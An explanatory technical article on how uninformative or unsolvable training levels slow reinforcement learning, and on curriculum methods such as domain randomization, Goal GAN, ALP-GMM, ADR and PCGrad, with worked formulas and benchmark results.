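# Unsolvable and uninformative levels in reinforcement learning, and unsupervised environment design

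## What a level is and how an agent learns from one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward from its surroundings, called the environment. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents trained in only one environment often do badly when its details change even slightly. Researchers therefore train agents on large families of environments, such as mazes of many shapes. The simplest way to do so is domain randomization (DR), which draws each training environment from a fixed distribution, usually a uniform one. Unsupervised environment design (UED) methods instead choose the training environments automatically, in response to what the agent can currently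 do. Both approaches face the difficulty that a large family contains many environments that no agent could complete, and many others that the agent in training completes every time.

### A maze, an episode and a score

The most common test bed in this field is a small grid maze from the open-source package Minigrid. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with 15 × 15 tiles and a wall around the edge, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 tiles for a start position, a goal and up to 50 pieces of wall. At each time step the agent turns or moves forward. An episode is one attempt at the maze, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

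The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here it is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights. The only reward comes at the goal and equals 1 − 0.9(M/T), where M is the number of steps the agent took and T is the maximum length of an episode. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

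R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, sets how fast the weight falls. Dennis and colleagues used 0.995. With a limit of 250 steps, an agent that reaches the goal after 50 steps receives a reward of 0.82 and a return of about 0.64. If it takes 200 steps, the reward is 0.28 and the return is about 0.10. An agent that never reaches the goal gets zero, no matter how close it came.

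The agent observes only the 5 × 5 patch of maze tiles in front of it and the direction it is facing. Two junctions in different corners can look identical, and the right turn may depend on what the agent saw twenty steps earlier. A fully visible environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. The maze is a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) because the policy receives observations instead of states. Dennis and colleagues gave their agents a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next, so that the policy could use earlier observations from the episode.

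### How an episode changes the policy

A return of 0.10 is a good result in a long, winding maze and a poor one in an open room, so the learning algorithm has to compare each episode's return with an expected return. The value function V(s) is the average return that the current policy would collect from state s onwards. In practice, a second neural network, the critic, learns to predict this value from what the agent has observed.

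The advantage of an action is the average return after taking that action minus the value of the state, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). In practice, it measures how much better the return was than predicted. Suppose the critic predicts 0.30 at the start of a maze. An episode with a return of 0.64 then yields an advantage estimate of +0.34, and a failed episode yields −0.30.

Estimates from whole episodes are noisy, since one lucky turn can decide the outcome. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, sets out the usual remedy, which starts from the critic's error over a single step:

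δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The advantage estimate is then a weighted sum of these errors, δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the sum reduces to the full return minus the critic's prediction. Smaller values of λ rely more on the critic, which reduces noise but adds the critic's mistakes to the estimate. Several methods described later also use these one-step errors to decide which mazes the agent should practice more.

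Policy-gradient algorithms use the advantage to change the policy directly. For each action the agent took, they compute the change in the weights that would make the action more likely, multiply it by the advantage estimate, and average over the batch:

g = average of ∇ log π(a | o) · Â

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after observation o, and Â is the advantage estimate. An action becomes more probable when the results that follow it are better than predicted, and less probable when they are worse.

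This formula explains why some mazes contribute nothing to learning. If the goal sits behind an unbroken wall, every episode returns zero, whatever the agent does. Because the action probabilities always sum to one, the updates that raise some probabilities and lower others cancel on average when every action gives the same return. For full returns (λ = 1), this cancellation is exact whatever the critic predicts. Within a single batch, however, the updates need not cancel. The critic has no information at the start that the goal is out of reach, so it predicts a positive return, and the update then lowers the probability of whichever actions the agent happened to try. The maze therefore adds noise to training but no consistent direction. A maze that always gives the same positive return has the same effect.

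Nearly all the experiments in this field use one policy-gradient algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The plain method makes one update per batch of experience and then discards the batch. Several updates on the same batch would save data, but they often change the policy so much that performance collapses. PPO removes the incentive for large changes. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximizes the average of

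min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â )

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated interval. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage brings no further credit once it has become 20% more likely. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82; with no restraint on the update, the average was −0.39.

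PPO gathers each batch from many copies of the environment running in parallel. Dennis and colleagues used 30 copies, and Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) used 256 for the Minigrid runs in *No Regrets*. Each copy can hold a different maze, so the choice of mazes determines what the batch contains. Rutherford and colleagues tuned PPO for domain randomization and kept those settings for every other method, so differences between the final agents are more likely to come from the choice of mazes than from the learning rule.

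### From one maze to a space of levels

A family of mazes needs a description of what its members share and what varies. Dennis and colleagues introduced the *underspecified* POMDP, or UPOMDP, for this purpose. It is the list

M = ⟨A, O, Θ, S, 𝒯, I, R, γ⟩

of actions, observations, free parameters, states, transition function, observation function, reward function and discount factor. Only Θ is new compared with an ordinary POMDP. Each θ in Θ fixes everything that the description left open and so produces one complete environment, a level. In the maze, θ lists the positions of the start, the goal and the walls. *COvolve* (2026), a later work in which language models write the environments, also counts the size of the grid among its example parameters.

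The original definition lets the parameters θ change at every time step. Dennis and colleagues used this in an experiment with a simulated hopping robot, where θ was a sequence of extra forces on the joints, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) keeps the general definition. For mazes, θ stays fixed throughout an episode. Related work calls much the same structure a contextual MDP. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for instance, a "context" drawn at the start of each episode corresponds to θ. Jiang distinguishes the two by what the agent sees. The standard UPOMDP hides θ, so the agent has to explore to find out which maze it is in.

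Even in this toy family, the 169 tiles allow more than 10⁴⁷ arrangements of start, goal and exactly 50 walls. An agent cannot train on every level, as *PACE* (2026) notes of large or continuous parameter spaces in general, so something has to select the few it will train on.

The teacher chooses the levels, and the student is the agent being trained. A teacher can be another neural network, a rule for ranking stored mazes, or a random number generator. Dennis and colleagues define it as a function that takes the student's current policy and returns a probability distribution over levels. Under this definition, domain randomization is a teacher that returns the same distribution for every policy. Many of the more elaborate teachers are designed to choose levels with high regret, which is the best return achievable on a level minus the student's return.

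### Kinds of level

For a teacher, the most important fact about a level is how often the student succeeds on it. Let p be that success rate.

| Kind of level | Example in the maze | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | Walls enclose the goal on all sides | 0 for every possible policy |
| Too hard for now | A path exists, but it is long and the student never completes it | 0 for this student |
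| Partly solved | The student sometimes finds the goal and sometimes gets lost | Between 0 and 1 |
| Mastered | The student reaches the goal on every attempt | 1 for this student |
| Trivial | The goal lies just in front of the start | High even for a policy with no navigation skill |

Whether a level is unsolvable or trivial depends on the level alone. The other three labels also depend on the student, so they change during training. A maze that is too hard in the first hour may be partly solved in the third and mastered by the tenth. A level is uninformative for the current student if the student always fails or always succeeds on it. This includes every kind of level in the table except partly solved levels and trivial levels that a beginner still occasionally fails. Rutherford and colleagues measure this with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on the level.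 Learnability is zero when the student always fails or always succeeds, and highest when the student succeeds half the time.

A student can still learn from a level at p = 1, although the table suggests otherwise. It always reaches the goal but may take a detour on some attempts, and because the maze reward falls with the number of steps, the returns then differ and the policy can improve. The student becomes faster, but it does not learn to solve anything it could not solve before.

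When p = 0, failed episodes alone do not show whether a level is unsolvable or only too hard for now, because the return is zero every time in both cases. Even 100 attempts may not settle the question. A student with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail all 100 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The distinction matters because a teacher should discard an unsolvable level for good but come back to a hard one when the student has improved.

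A search algorithm with access to a maze's full map can check whether any path joins start and goal. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their test mazes to solvable ones, meaning those where the agent can reach the goal state. For a robot on rough ground, there is generally no such simple check. Establishing the best achievable return on a level would require the optimal policy for that level, and finding good policies is what training is meant to do.

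### Three things that "generalizes" can mean

An agent generalizes when it succeeds on levels it has not trained on. Researchers measure this in at least three ways, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

One measure is success on new random levels from the training family. The Procgen benchmark, a suite of video games with automatically generated levels, uses this measure. Kirk and colleagues describe its standard protocol as training on a fixed set of 200 levels per game and testing on the full distribution of levels. Many studies also report the generalization gap, the difference between performance in training and in testing. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on this gap alone, since an agent that acts at random in both settings has a gap of zero.

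A second measure is success on held-out levels with a structure that random generation seldom produces. Dennis and colleagues tested their agents on hand-drawn mazes, including a labyrinth and a grid of sixteen connected rooms, which 50 randomly placed walls would almost never resemble. The agent gets no further training on these levels, and researchers call this zero-shot transfer. Such tests resemble tasks that people care about, but a few hand-drawn mazes are an arbitrary sample, and an agent may do well for reasons specific to them.

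The third is worst-case success. No one can search 10⁴⁷ mazes for the worst one, so Rutherford and colleagues use a milder version, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). They sample 10,000 random solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, and select the α% of levels where it did worst. Then they run the agent again on those levels and report its average success rate. The second run is needed because some of the selected levels may have scored low only through bad luck. An agent that always solves 9,900 of the levels and never solves the other 100 has an average success rate of 99% but a CVaR of zero at α = 1.

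These measures can give different results in real experiments too. In Rutherford and colleagues' Minigrid runs, most training methods scored about the same on hand-designed mazes, while one was clearly ahead on the worst-case levels. Success on the worst-case levels also doesn't imply success on hand-designed mazes, because the hardest 1% of mazes with randomly scattered walls are unlikely to include a labyrinth. Kirk and colleagues point out more generally that improving one kind of generalization could harm another, so a claim that a training method yields "more general" agents means little unless it specifies the test levels.

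Domain randomization is appealing because it requires no model of the student and gives every maze in the family some chance of appearing. A wide training distribution may be enough to produce agents that succeed in all three senses, or the levels may have to be chosen according to what the student can already do.

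## Why uniformly sampled levels teach so little (2017–2021)

Domain randomization became popular in robotics as a way to cope with inaccurate simulators. No simulator exactly reproduces the lighting, friction and wear of the real world, so a network that works well in simulation can fail on a real robot. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, proposed varying the simulation so widely that reality would be one more variant. Others had already tried versions of this idea. Sadeghi and Levine, for example, had flown a real quadrotor with a policy trained only on varied simulated scenes.

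Tobin and colleagues tested the idea on a network that locates an object on a table from a single camera image. Each training image had random textures, lights and camera position, and up to ten distracting objects. The images did not have to look realistic. On 480 real photographs, the network's error averaged about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. Accuracy fell sharply when the training images used fewer than 1,000 different textures. When distracting objects appeared, a network trained without them was off by 7.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for the fully randomized version. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

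This was supervised learning, in which every training image comes with the correct answer. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) distinguishes relevant properties, such as an object's position, from irrelevant ones, such as its texture. Randomizing the texture leaves the answer unchanged, and every image still gives the network an error to learn from. In reinforcement learning, the free parameters often determine whether the task is possible. For example, moving one wall can put the goal of a maze out of reach. The agent also receives no correct answers, only the returns of its own attempts. Adding variety can therefore add levels from which the agent learns nothing.

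### The gradient on a single level

For a reward that is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a short derivation shows how much a level can teach. The expected return on the level is then simply the success rate p. For one episode, let G be the sum of ∇ log π(a | o) over all the actions the student took. G is the change in the network's weights that would make the whole episode more likely. The policy gradient is the average of the return multiplied by G, and failed episodes contribute nothing to it, so

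∇p = p · E[G | success]

where E[G | success] is the average of G over successful episodes. Over all episodes, G averages to zero, since probabilities sum to one:

p · E[G | success] + (1 − p) · E[G | failure] = 0

Combining the two equations gives

∇p = p(1 − p) · ( E[G | success] − E[G | failure] )

The gradient is zero at p = 0, where there are no successes to compare with the failures, and at p = 1, where there are no failures.

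The factor p(1 − p) is the learnability of the level. The expression in parentheses measures how differently the student acts when it succeeds and when it fails. For example, in a maze with a single junction, where the student turns the correct way with probability p and one weight sets the log-odds of that choice, the expression in parentheses equals 1 and the gradient is exactly p(1 − p). The gradient is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, which is about 25 times smaller.

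However, learnability is only a rough guide to the size of the gradient. Suppose the student always walks to a gate that opens at random in half of all episodes. Its success rate is 50%, so learnability is at its maximum, but the student behaves the same way whether it wins or loses, so the gradient is zero. The success rate that gives the largest gradient also depends on the level. In a maze with ten junctions in a row, all governed by the same weight, the gradient is largest when the student solves the maze about 39% of the time. The formula also scores each level separately, although updates from two informative levels can conflict.

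### How unsolvable levels use up the training steps

In a hypothetical example, a student trains for one episode on each of 1,000 uniformly sampled mazes. Of these, 600 are unsolvable, the student has mastered 300, and it solves the remaining 100 half the time. A failed episode runs to the 250-step limit, and a successful one takes 50 steps.

| Kind of level | Levels | Average steps per episode | Total steps | Share of steps |
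|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 600 | 250 | 150,000 | 83% |
| Mastered | 300 | 50 | 15,000 | 8% |
| Solved half the time | 100 | 150 | 15,000 | 8% |

Only 15,000 of the 180,000 steps, about 8%, fall on levels where the student can learn to succeed more often. PPO averages its updates over a batch of steps, so the other levels add noise and reduce the useful part of the update to about one-twelfth of what it would be if the whole batch came from informative levels.

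In this example, removing the unsolvable levels would raise the informative share to 50%, while removing the mastered ones would raise it only to 9%. The difference arises because failures last five times as long as successes. In a walking task where a fall ends the episode, failures can be short, so mastered levels may take up more of the time.

The shares also change during training. As the student masters the 100 informative levels, the useful share falls toward zero unless some levels that were too hard become learnable. These numbers are invented, but real families of levels can be just as lopsided. In Kinetix, a later 2D physics environment, most random levels are trivial or unsolvable.

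### Levels without signal still change the policy

The student's weights can change even when the reward contributes no gradient, partly because of the critic. When λ is below 1, the advantage estimate for an action depends heavily on how the critic's prediction changes over the next few steps. Suppose the student is in an unsolvable maze and enters a corridor that resembles those leading to the goal in other mazes, and the prediction rises from 0.30 to 0.40. With γ = 0.995, the one-step error is 0.995 × 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.098, so the update makes entering the corridor more likely, although it cannot lead to the goal.

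A negative error corrects this only when the episode ends without a reward. If that happens 100 steps later and λ = 0.95, the correction has a weight of (0.995 × 0.95)¹⁰⁰, or less than 0.4%, in the estimate for the earlier step. If the critic is right on average across all the mazes that look alike, these errors cancel over a large enough batch and leave only noise, because in some of those mazes the corridor does lead to the goal. If the critic is still learning, the errors may not cancel.

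The other common cause is the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out, which programmers add so that the agent does not settle on one behavior too early. On a level without signal, only the bonus pushes the policy in a consistent direction, toward more randomness. In the example above, the bonus acts on all 180,000 steps and the useful reward gradient on only 15,000, so the bonus has twelve times the weight, relative to the reward, that it would have on the informative levels alone. Because the same network handles every maze, randomness it acquires in unsolvable mazes can carry over to solvable ones. On mastered levels the effect is limited, because the reward gradient returns as soon as the added randomness causes some failures.

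A dense reward, which is given for partial progress, reduces the problem. Returns then differ even if every episode fails, so a robot rewarded for moving forward can learn to walk on a track it will never finish. But dense rewards can also teach the wrong behavior. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) penalized a simulated four-legged robot at every step by its distance from a target position, and the robot learned to stand still. The same reward worked perfectly for a simple moving point that only had to travel in a straight line. Designers who cannot tell in advance whether a dense reward will help have a reason to keep the sparse reward and change the training tasks instead.

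### Practicing at intermediate difficulty

In experiments by Florensa and colleagues, the environment stays the same and the goal moves, so each goal position serves as a level. They call a goal one of intermediate difficulty if the current policy reaches it between 10% and 90% of the time. Below that range the student sees too little reward, and above it there is little left to improve. Results were much the same with any lower limit up to 25% and any upper limit from 75%.

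Such goals are harder to find than to define, because they change as the student improves. Goal GAN finds them with a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of neural networks. After each round of training, the program uses the student's success rate on each goal it just tried to label that goal as intermediate or not. One network learns to tell the two groups apart, while the other, the generator, learns to produce new goals that the first would classify as intermediate. A third of the training goals come from a store of earlier ones, so that the student does not forget how to reach them. The generator first learns to imitate positions that the untrained student happens to visit, because the student's success rate on almost any other goal would be zero.

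Florensa and colleagues tested Goal GAN on the four-legged robot in an open square and a U-shaped maze. The robot received a reward only when it came close to its goal. Over ten runs, Goal GAN learned to reach the feasible goals faster than uniform sampling, which did very poorly because most goals were impossible or still out of reach. Only about 20% of the goals that Goal GAN trained on were of intermediate difficulty at any time, but it performed almost as well as a much less efficient procedure that sampled goals uniformly and kept only the intermediate ones. This suggests that a teacher can help a great deal even if it often picks goals of the wrong difficulty.

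In another experiment, Florensa and colleagues varied the share of impossible goals by adding dimensions to a space in which a point could move only within a narrow region. The reachable share of the space fell from 20% in two dimensions to about 0.02% in six. As it shrank, performance fell with uniform sampling, but much less with Goal GAN.

### Practicing where performance changes

An intermediate success rate does not guarantee that the student is learning, as the randomly opening gate shows. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, raised this objection to Goal GAN, which could keep returning to goals where the student succeeds only some of the time and has stopped improving. They proposed choosing levels by learning progress, the change in the student's return over time.

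Their teacher, ALP-GMM, records the return on each new level and finds the most similar level in the student's history. The absolute difference between the two returns is the absolute learning progress (ALP):

ALP = | r_new − r_old |

Because ALP-GMM uses the absolute value of learning progress, the student also returns to levels where it is getting worse. ALP-GMM fits a Gaussian mixture model (GMM) to the 250 most recent levels, grouping them into two to ten bell-shaped clusters by their parameters and the student's progress on them. It draws 20% of new levels uniformly to find new areas, and the rest from the clusters in proportion to their average progress.

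The objection to Goal GAN still partly applies to this measure. If the reward is either 1 or 0, an unchanged student that succeeds with probability p gets different results on two attempts at the same level with probability 2p(1 − p). The randomly opening gate would therefore show high "progress" forever. Portelas and colleagues used a graded reward, which reduces the problem but does not remove it, since a single lucky or unlucky episode still counts as progress.

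One test of ALP-GMM used Stump Tracks, in which a simulated robot walks along a track with upright obstacles, or stumps. Two parameters set their height and spacing. The robot earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if its head hits something. The student learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience, for 20 million steps in each of 32 runs. A track counted as mastered if the student's reward exceeded 230.

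With stumps up to height 3, students trained with ALP-GMM mastered an average of 39.6% of the test tracks, while those trained on uniformly sampled tracks mastered 18.2%. Portelas and colleagues then raised the maximum height to 5, which added many impossible tracks to training, but kept the test tracks the same. The averages fell to 34.3% and 12.6%, respectively. Students in all these runs were rewarded for moving forward, so uniform sampling performed poorly here even with a dense reward.

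However, uniform sampling works well when the student can learn most of the levels. With a larger four-legged robot, for example, students trained on uniformly sampled tracks quickly mastered nearly all the test tracks, and ALP-GMM offered no advantage.

Portelas and colleagues also compared ALP-GMM with their own hand-designed curriculum, which moved a window from easy tracks to hard ones. The hand-designed curriculum helped the ordinary two-legged robot early on, but performance then declined because the window stayed on the hardest tracks and the student forgot the easier ones. On a harder family of tracks with twelve parameters, students reached 80% after 80 million steps with ALP-GMM and 68% with the hand-designed curriculum.

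### Widening the range from an easy start

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI kept domain randomization but widened the range of variation as the student improved. They call this automatic domain randomization (ADR) in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Training begins in a single simulated environment whose settings match measurements of the real robot. Each parameter, such as friction or the size of an object, has a lower and an upper bound that start out equal.

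From time to time, ADR sets one randomly chosen parameter to one of its bounds, draws the others from their current ranges, and records how well the student does. Once it has enough results for that bound, it widens the range if their average is above an upper threshold and narrows it if the average is below a lower one. The student therefore trains on harder variations only after it performs well at the edge of the current range.

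Akkaya and colleagues evaluated ADR on a robot hand that has to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or succeeded 50 times in a row. They compared a policy trained with ADR to one trained with fixed ranges that engineers had tuned by hand for an earlier version of the robot. After nearly 14 days of training each, the two policies did about equally well in simulation, averaging 40.5 successes with ADR and 42.5 with the fixed ranges. On the real hand, the ADR policy averaged 13.3 successes, the fixed-range policy 2.7, and a policy trained with ADR for much longer 32.0.

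The result supports the original belief that variety makes policies robust, since ADR's final ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide as the fixed ones (as a geometric mean over the parameters). It is weaker evidence against manual tuning, because the engineers had not adjusted their ranges to the new hardware and each average comes from one policy and ten trials.

In a separate simulation experiment, Akkaya and colleagues isolated the effect of starting with narrow ranges. They took the ranges that ADR had reached at four points in training and trained a new policy from scratch on each. All four learned more slowly than a policy whose ranges ADR widened gradually, and the wider the fixed ranges, the slower the learning. They suspected that a hard enough task with wide enough ranges would never produce enough reward to learn from. In the gradient formula, p would then be close to zero for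 nearly every level.

### A common test for the teachers

These methods had appeared with different robots, tasks and amounts of outside help. In *TeachMyAgent*, Romac, Portelas and colleagues (2021) compared them under the same conditions. They altered the mix of training levels in Stump Tracks in two opposite ways. For a mostly impossible family, they let stumps grow to height 9, although they considered anything above 3 impassable for the two-legged robot. That limit alone makes two-thirds of the tracks in the family impossible, and they put the total share of impossible tracks at almost 80%. For a mostly trivial family, they allowed "negative" heights, which the simulator turns into stumps of roughly zero height, so half the range consisted of added easy tracks. The test set was always the same 100 tracks, with stumps up to height 3.

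Some teachers need the location of the easy tracks as input. Romac and colleagues therefore ran each test both with a randomly placed starting region and with one of low, widely spaced stumps. The table gives the percentage of test tracks that students mastered after 20 million steps, averaged over 32 runs.

| Teacher | Mostly impossible, random start | Mostly impossible, easy start | Mostly trivial, random start | Mostly trivial, easy start |
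|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| ADR | 7.8 | 45.3 | 22.2 | 32.5 |
| Goal GAN | 12.7 | 39.7 | 38.4 | 45.6 |
| ALP-GMM | 43.5 | 48.4 | 43.0 | 44.3 |

Neither uniform sampling nor ALP-GMM needs a starting region, and ALP-GMM used one only in the easy-start runs. ADR depends on its starting region almost completely when most tracks are impossible, because its range cannot grow if the student fails at the initial track. Goal GAN has the same weakness when most tracks are impossible, but it still works when most are trivial, because a random starting region is then more likely to contain something the student can do.

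Another of the benchmark's tests suggests that the extra levels hurt students more than losing most of their training time. Romac and colleagues trained students on the original range of heights, but after 7 million steps and again after 14 million, they erased everything the students had learned. With uniform sampling, these students still mastered 27.8% of the test tracks, although they had only the last 6 million steps to learn in. Students in the two altered families had all 20 million steps and mastered 18.0%.

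ALP-GMM's strong results deserve some caution because three of the four people who wrote *TeachMyAgent* had also helped develop the method. However, *TeachMyAgent* tried a similar number of settings for each method, about 70, before the comparison. The tests also measure only one kind of generalization, success on new tracks from a familiar two-parameter family.

ADR also needs difficulty to change smoothly, because a single band of impossible levels can stop its range from growing, even if the levels beyond are possible. When Romac and colleagues cut the range of tracks into pieces and shuffled them, so that possible and impossible tracks lay side by side, ADR students mastered only 17% of the test tracks even with an easy start, compared with 30.3% for students trained on uniformly sampled tracks.

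Their hardest test, Parkour, combines these difficulties. Six parameters control the terrain, the water level and objects to climb, and most combinations produce impossible levels. The student's body is a two-legged walker, a fish or a chimpanzee, and the teacher is not told which. The best teachers were again those that needed no outside knowledge, but no teacher got the walker to succeed on 60% of its test tracks or the fish on 50%. ADR, starting from a random point, did worse than uniform sampling. No teacher got the chimpanzee past 1%, even though Romac and colleagues trained it to a high standard by restricting training to a suitable part of the same parameter space.

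## When learning on one level undoes learning on another (2019–2026)

The teachers described so far look for levels that give the student a learning signal, but even a batch made entirely of such levels can fail to improve the student. The student uses one network for all levels, so an update that raises its success rate on one maze can lower it on another. Suppose two mazes contain junctions that look the same within the student's 5 × 5 view, but the goal lies to the left in one and to the right in the other. The student solves each maze half the time, so both have the highest possible learnability. Unless its recurrent network can tell the mazes apart from what it saw earlier, making a left turn more likely helps in one maze exactly as much as it hurts in the other, and the two updates cancel. This is called gradient interference, and removing unsolvable and mastered levels does not prevent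 it.

### Conflicting directions and the PCGrad rule

A network with two weights can show the effect. Suppose the gradient for task 1, the direction of small weight changes that improves it fastest, is g₁ = (1, 0), and the gradient for task 2 is g₂ = (−2, 1). A small step improves a task if its inner product with that task's gradient is positive. Ordinary training follows the average of the two gradients, (−0.5, 0.5), whose inner products with g₁ and g₂ are −0.5 and 1.5, so the step makes task 1 worse while improving task 2.

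Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a correction called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, which means that the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. PCGrad then removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

and the same with the roles reversed. It leaves gradients that do not conflict as they are. In the example, g₁ · g₂ = −2, so

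g₁′ = (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4)
g₂′ = (−2, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The average of the two projected gradients is (0.1, 0.7), and its inner products with the original gradients are 0.1 and 0.5, so both tasks improve. PCGrad adds the projected gradients instead of averaging them, which doubles the step but does not change its direction. With more than two tasks, PCGrad projects each gradient against the others one at a time, in random order.

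For small steps, the correction slows the two tasks' combined improvement. The plain average and the PCGrad average happen to be equally long here, but the plain average improves combined performance by 1.0 per unit of step size and the PCGrad average by only 0.6. No direction improves combined performance faster than the plain average, so conflict alone is no reason to abandon it, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that conflict does harm when two other conditions also hold. One gradient must be much larger than the other, so that it dominates the average, and the objective must have high curvature, so that the gradients change quickly along the step and predict its effect badly.

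Curvature can make PCGrad better than the plain average. Suppose that moving the first weight by x lowers combined performance by an extra 5x². At a step size of 1, the plain average moves that weight by 0.5, and the resulting reduction of 1.25 turns the expected gain of 1.0 into a loss of 0.25. PCGrad moves it by only 0.1, which reduces the gain by 0.05 and leaves 0.55. With a step one-tenth as long, the plain average is ahead again, with a gain of about 0.09 compared with 0.06 for PCGrad. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two tasks, a single PCGrad update is at least as good as an ordinary one if the conflict between the gradients, their difference in size, the curvature and the step size are all large enough.

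### Robot tasks with and without projection

Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as reaching for a point or pressing a button. One network had to learn 10 tasks at once in one version and 50 in another. The SAC algorithm with PCGrad solved all 10 tasks and about 70% of the 50, while SAC alone learned fewer than half of the tasks in each version. Separate networks, one per task, eventually did as well as PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50.

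These results show that PCGrad outperformed the ordinary method as Yu and colleagues ran it, but not that conflict was the reason. For direct evidence, Yu and colleagues examined the gradients on two tasks, reaching and button-pressing, over the first 100 iterations of training. Curvature was high throughout. Until the network started to learn the second task, conflicting gradients usually also met the theorem's condition on conflict and size. But the second task had provided no useful reward signal before then, so this measurement does not clearly distinguish interference from a missing signal.

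*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reran the comparison with a stronger baseline. The baseline was unitary scalarization, the ordinary method of adding up the losses of all tasks with equal weight, strengthened with a larger store of past experience, a penalty on large weights in the policy network, and rewards rescaled to a common range. With these standard measures, neither PCGrad nor the other special optimizers tested did significantly better than the summed loss on 10 or 50 tasks. PCGrad's average was slightly higher on the 50 tasks, but a run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the summed loss, because PCGrad needs a separate gradient for every task.

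Kurin and colleagues suspect that the original baseline did poorly because its rewards were not rescaled. That would fit Yu and colleagues' account, since tasks with large rewards produce large gradients, so rescaling removes one of the three conditions for harm without any projection. Kurin and colleagues also prove that PCGrad amounts to reweighting the tasks' losses at each update, with partly random weights when there are more than two tasks. They tuned all methods on a limited budget and do not rule out that summing the losses fails elsewhere.

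Mazes may be one such case, for two reasons. Rewards are already on the same scale in every maze, so rescaling has little to correct. Yu and colleagues also gave their networks a code identifying the task, which a maze agent never gets.

### When success attracts more learning

In reinforcement learning, the student generates its own data, so on a level where it rarely succeeds, few of its episodes contain anything worth imitating. In supervised learning, by contrast, poor performance on a task produces large errors and therefore large updates. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) show in *Ray Interference* how the student's dependence on its own data can turn a mild conflict between tasks into a long plateau.

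Their smallest example has two situations and two actions. The agent earns 1 for the action that matches the situation and 0 for the other. Each situation has its own weight, and a third weight, which both share, favors one action over the other everywhere. Raising the shared weight therefore helps in one situation and hurts in the other. Let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates, and let u₁ = p₁(1 − p₁) and u₂ = p₂(1 − p₂), the same factor that sets the size of the gradient on a single level. If training follows the sum of the two gradients in very small steps, the success rates change at the speeds

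dp₁/dt = u₁(2u₁ − u₂)
dp₂/dt = u₂(2u₂ − u₁)

The agent gets worse at task 1 whenever u₂ is more than twice u₁. Suppose it starts with success rates of 5% on task 1 and 30% on task 2. Then u₁ = 0.0475 and u₂ = 0.21, so p₂ rises at a speed of 0.078 while p₁ falls at 0.005. Task 1 has a learning signal, and the agent would improve at it if it trained on that task alone. Under the equations, its success rate on task 1 instead drops to about 1% before recovering, by which time it solves task 2 about 98% of the time. The recovery starts at a speed below 0.0003, more than 200 times slower than task 2 improved at the beginning. On a learning curve, the agent seems to have stopped learning at this point.

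Schaul and colleagues find that such plateaus depend on the combination of shared weights and the agent's control over its own data. When runs started from low success rates, about 20% went through a period in which the combined success rate rose by no more than 0.00001 per unit of time. Very flat plateaus largely disappeared when each task had its own network, when the agent chose its training actions at random, or when it learned from correct answers. With eight tasks instead of two, agents usually learned a few and then mastered the others one at a time, and each plateau was much longer than the one before.

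PCGrad would solve only part of this problem. In the two-task example, its rule gives dp₁/dt = 1.5u₁², so task 1 no longer gets worse. But at a success rate of 5%, task 1 improves at a rate of only 0.003, because the agent still collects few successes to learn from.

Schaul and colleagues expect the problem to be milder when an agent also learns from data that its current policy did not produce. SAC does this by reusing stored experience, so the summed loss's good results on Meta-World may not carry over to PPO, which keeps no such store.

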